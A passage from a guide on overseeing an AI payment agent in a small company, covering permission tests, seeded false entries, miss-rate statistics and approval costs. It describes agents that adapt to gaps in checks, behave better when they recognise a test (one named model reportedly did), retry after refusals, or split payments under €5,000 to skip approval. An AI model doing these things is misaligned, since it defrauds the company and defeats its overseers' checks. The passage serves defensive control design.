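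In a company that uses an agent, the incentives that matter are those of the people who benefit from the agent's speed. A finance manager who has promised faster payments may approve every request to raise a limit. The company should therefore test what people do after a check finds a problem, and keep a dated list of known weaknesses. If the same weakness is still on the list after six months, buying another monitor is unlikely to help.

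### Mapping what the agent can do

A test should start with the agent's actual permissions, which may differ from the documented ones. The IT provider logs in with each of the agent's credentials and tries everything the agent should be unable to do. It tries to raise the payment limit, change a supplier's account number, delete an old ledger entry, open the mailbox for inquiries, create a user and redirect the log. It uses a test supplier and a few dummy entries to avoid disturbing real payments.

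A failed attempt is better evidence of the separation than a settings page, which may not cover every route. The IT provider also has to try any other passwords that the agent's credentials can reach, and repeat the test after each software update. The owner can test people in a similar way by asking the finance manager to try to get a refused payment through alone.

### Seeding false entries and withholding confirmations

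Next, the company can plant false entries and see who notices. The owner and the outside accountant prepare the entries and keep the list where neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can read it. Any money paid out goes to an account the company owns under a test supplier's name.

Sending the agent false invoices tests the agent and the gate. To test the checkers, the accountant has to put false entries directly into the ledger under the agent's name, because an honest agent might never produce any.

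| What the tester does | Who should notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a second invoice for an order the company has paid | The gate | Before payment |
| Changes the test supplier's account number for ten minutes | The program that reads the record of changes | Before the next payment |
| Records a payment that the bank never made | The bookkeeper's software | Same day |
| Enters a refund due in 30 days that no supplier has agreed to | The bookkeeper | One week |
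| Holds back one day's bank statement | The bookkeeper | Next working day |
| Asks a supplier not to answer a request for a statement | The bookkeeper | Five working days |

The last two rows test whether anyone treats a missing record as a problem. At UBS, nobody noticed for months that an important control report had stopped. The bookkeeper fails by marking the day as reconciled when the statement is missing, or by accepting the agent's copy of it.

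For each entry, the accountant records when it appeared, who noticed it and when, and what that person did next. How quickly an entry is caught matters as much as whether it is caught. If a check finds every duplicate payment but takes 20 working days to do so, an agent that makes one €4,200 duplicate each working day will have overpaid €84,000 by the time anyone notices the first.

Seeding also helps estimate how many errors go undiscovered, an unknown that makes the loss data unreliable. If the checkers catch 240 of 300 seeded entries, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find eight genuine errors in the same period, the likely total is 8 / 0.8 = 10, so about two remain undiscovered. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, which may well be too optimistic.

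### What 300 catches prove

Suppose the checkers catch all 300 seeded entries. If they miss a share *p* of such entries, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of a perfect score is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At *p* = 1%, this is 4.9%. A miss rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%" means. Dividing 3 by the number of entries gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

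| Entries seeded | Entries missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The result applies only to the kinds of entry that the company seeded, in the proportions it used. If the 300 consisted of 100 duplicates, 100 wrong account numbers and 100 missing payments, the limit for each kind is 3%, because each had only 100 trials. That test would not measure how often the checkers miss false refunds. If false refunds make up a tenth of the real errors and the checkers miss them all, the overall miss rate is at least 10%, even though the checkers caught every seeded entry.

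The accountant should also vary the supplier, amount, date and wording of the entries. A fixed program that catches one duplicate will catch 299 more just like it, so 300 identical entries amount to a single trial.

A small company that adds five seeded entries a week to its usual 50 invoices would need 60 weeks to reach 300. It can run all 300 through a copy of the software in an afternoon, but that tests only the software. A smaller number spread over ordinary weeks is a better test of the bookkeeper's part.

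### An agent that adapts

The calculation assumes that future false entries will resemble the seeded ones. That assumption is reasonable for random mistakes, but much less so for an agent that notices which entries get through.

Klein entered false trades at Macquarie and soon switched to future-dated ones, which the daily reconciliation left out. A test with 300 ordinary false trades might still have given the reconciliation a perfect score. Random errors would rarely hit such a gap, but someone who finds it can use it repeatedly.

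An agent may also recognise the test and behave better during it, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. An agent that spots seeded invoices could handle them more carefully than real ones, so the seeded invoices should arrive through the same mailbox and in the same formats as real ones.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose a check misses 1% of false requests at random, and the agent can freely try again after each refusal. It has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. If the gate instead stops all payments to a supplier after the first refusal until the bookkeeper has looked into it, the agent usually gets one attempt. For an agent that adapts, the response to the first caught request can matter more than a small improvement in the miss rate.

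The company can test the separation by paying a tester, or instructing a separate model, to get a false payment through by any route the agent has. The tester should know the rules and the timetable. If the tester succeeds, the company has found a gap it can close. A failed attempt shows only that this tester did not find a gap in the time allowed. Unlike a random sample of 300, a search by a clever opponent has no known error rate.

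### The costs of separation

Separation also costs money when it delays payments. Suppose suppliers that account for a fifth of payments by value offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days. If the bookkeeper takes a two-week holiday and nobody else can approve payments, the company loses the 2% discount on €84,000, or €1,680. Having the owner approve payments during the holiday would cost much less.

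Restrictions also reduce what the agent can do, as CaMeL's policy checks did in the banking tests. People have to do the tasks the agent can't finish, and the time this takes is one of the gate's drawbacks.

The easiest cost to miss is that of paying for approvals after they have become routine. PwC found that manual processing and heavy workloads at Société Générale had made some controls ineffective. Staff had also confused clearing a difference with confirming that the explanation for it was true. A bookkeeper who approves everything in the queue without checking costs as much as one who checks each payment, and their logs look the same. Seeding the queue with payments that should be rejected can show whether the bookkeeper is checking.

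### Three ways to approve the agent's payments

A company can have the bookkeeper approve every payment, approve only those above a threshold, or review payments after they have gone out. In all three cases, the agent still has no access to its payment limit, the supplier list or the bookkeeper's copy of the bank statement, because blocking that access takes little effort once somebody has set up the permissions.

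Suppose the invoice agent makes 2,500 payments over 50 working weeks. Each week, 30 are below €5,000 and average €1,400, and the other 20 average €8,400. One payment in a hundred is wrong, whatever its size. The bookkeeper spends two minutes on each approval and catches 90% of the wrong payments. Later reviews find the rest, and the company recovers 80% of the money, which takes one hour for each wrong payment. The bookkeeper's time costs €40 an hour.

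| Yearly result | Approve every payment | Approve from €5,000 | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on approvals | 83 hours | 33 hours | None |
| Wrong payments sent | 2.5 | 16 | 25 |
| Amount wrongly paid | €10,500 | €29,400 | €105,000 |
| Amount never recovered | €2,100 | €5,880 | €21,000 |
| Total cost, with the bookkeeper's time | €5,500 | €7,900 | €22,000 |

The table doesn't count the later reviews, which all three need. On these figures, the small company should approve everything, which would take less than two hours of work a week.

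That answer depends on the bookkeeper catching 90% of wrong payments. If the bookkeeper gets tired of routine payments and catches only 60%, approving everything costs €12,100 a year, and the threshold becomes cheaper as long as the catch rate stays at 90% for the shorter queue. The two cost the same when the catch rate for the full queue is about 80%. The company can measure that rate by planting 100 wrong payments in the full queue over a few months. If the bookkeeper catches 90 of them, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, and approving everything is still the better choice.

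The answer also depends on scale. A company with 10,000 such payments a day would need about 42 people working eight hours a day to approve them all, or 17 to approve only those of €5,000 or more. It would have strong reasons to leave the small payments to programs and have people approve only the large or unusual ones.

These averages cover mistakes, but an agent that misbehaves or follows a planted instruction can split a large payment into parts of €4,900 that nobody has to approve. It could then send up to the gate's limit of €60,000 a day, as it could with no approvals at all. The company can prevent most of this with a second limit of, say, €12,000 a day on payments that skip approval. The small payments usually total €8,400 a day, so this limit would seldom delay a genuine one.
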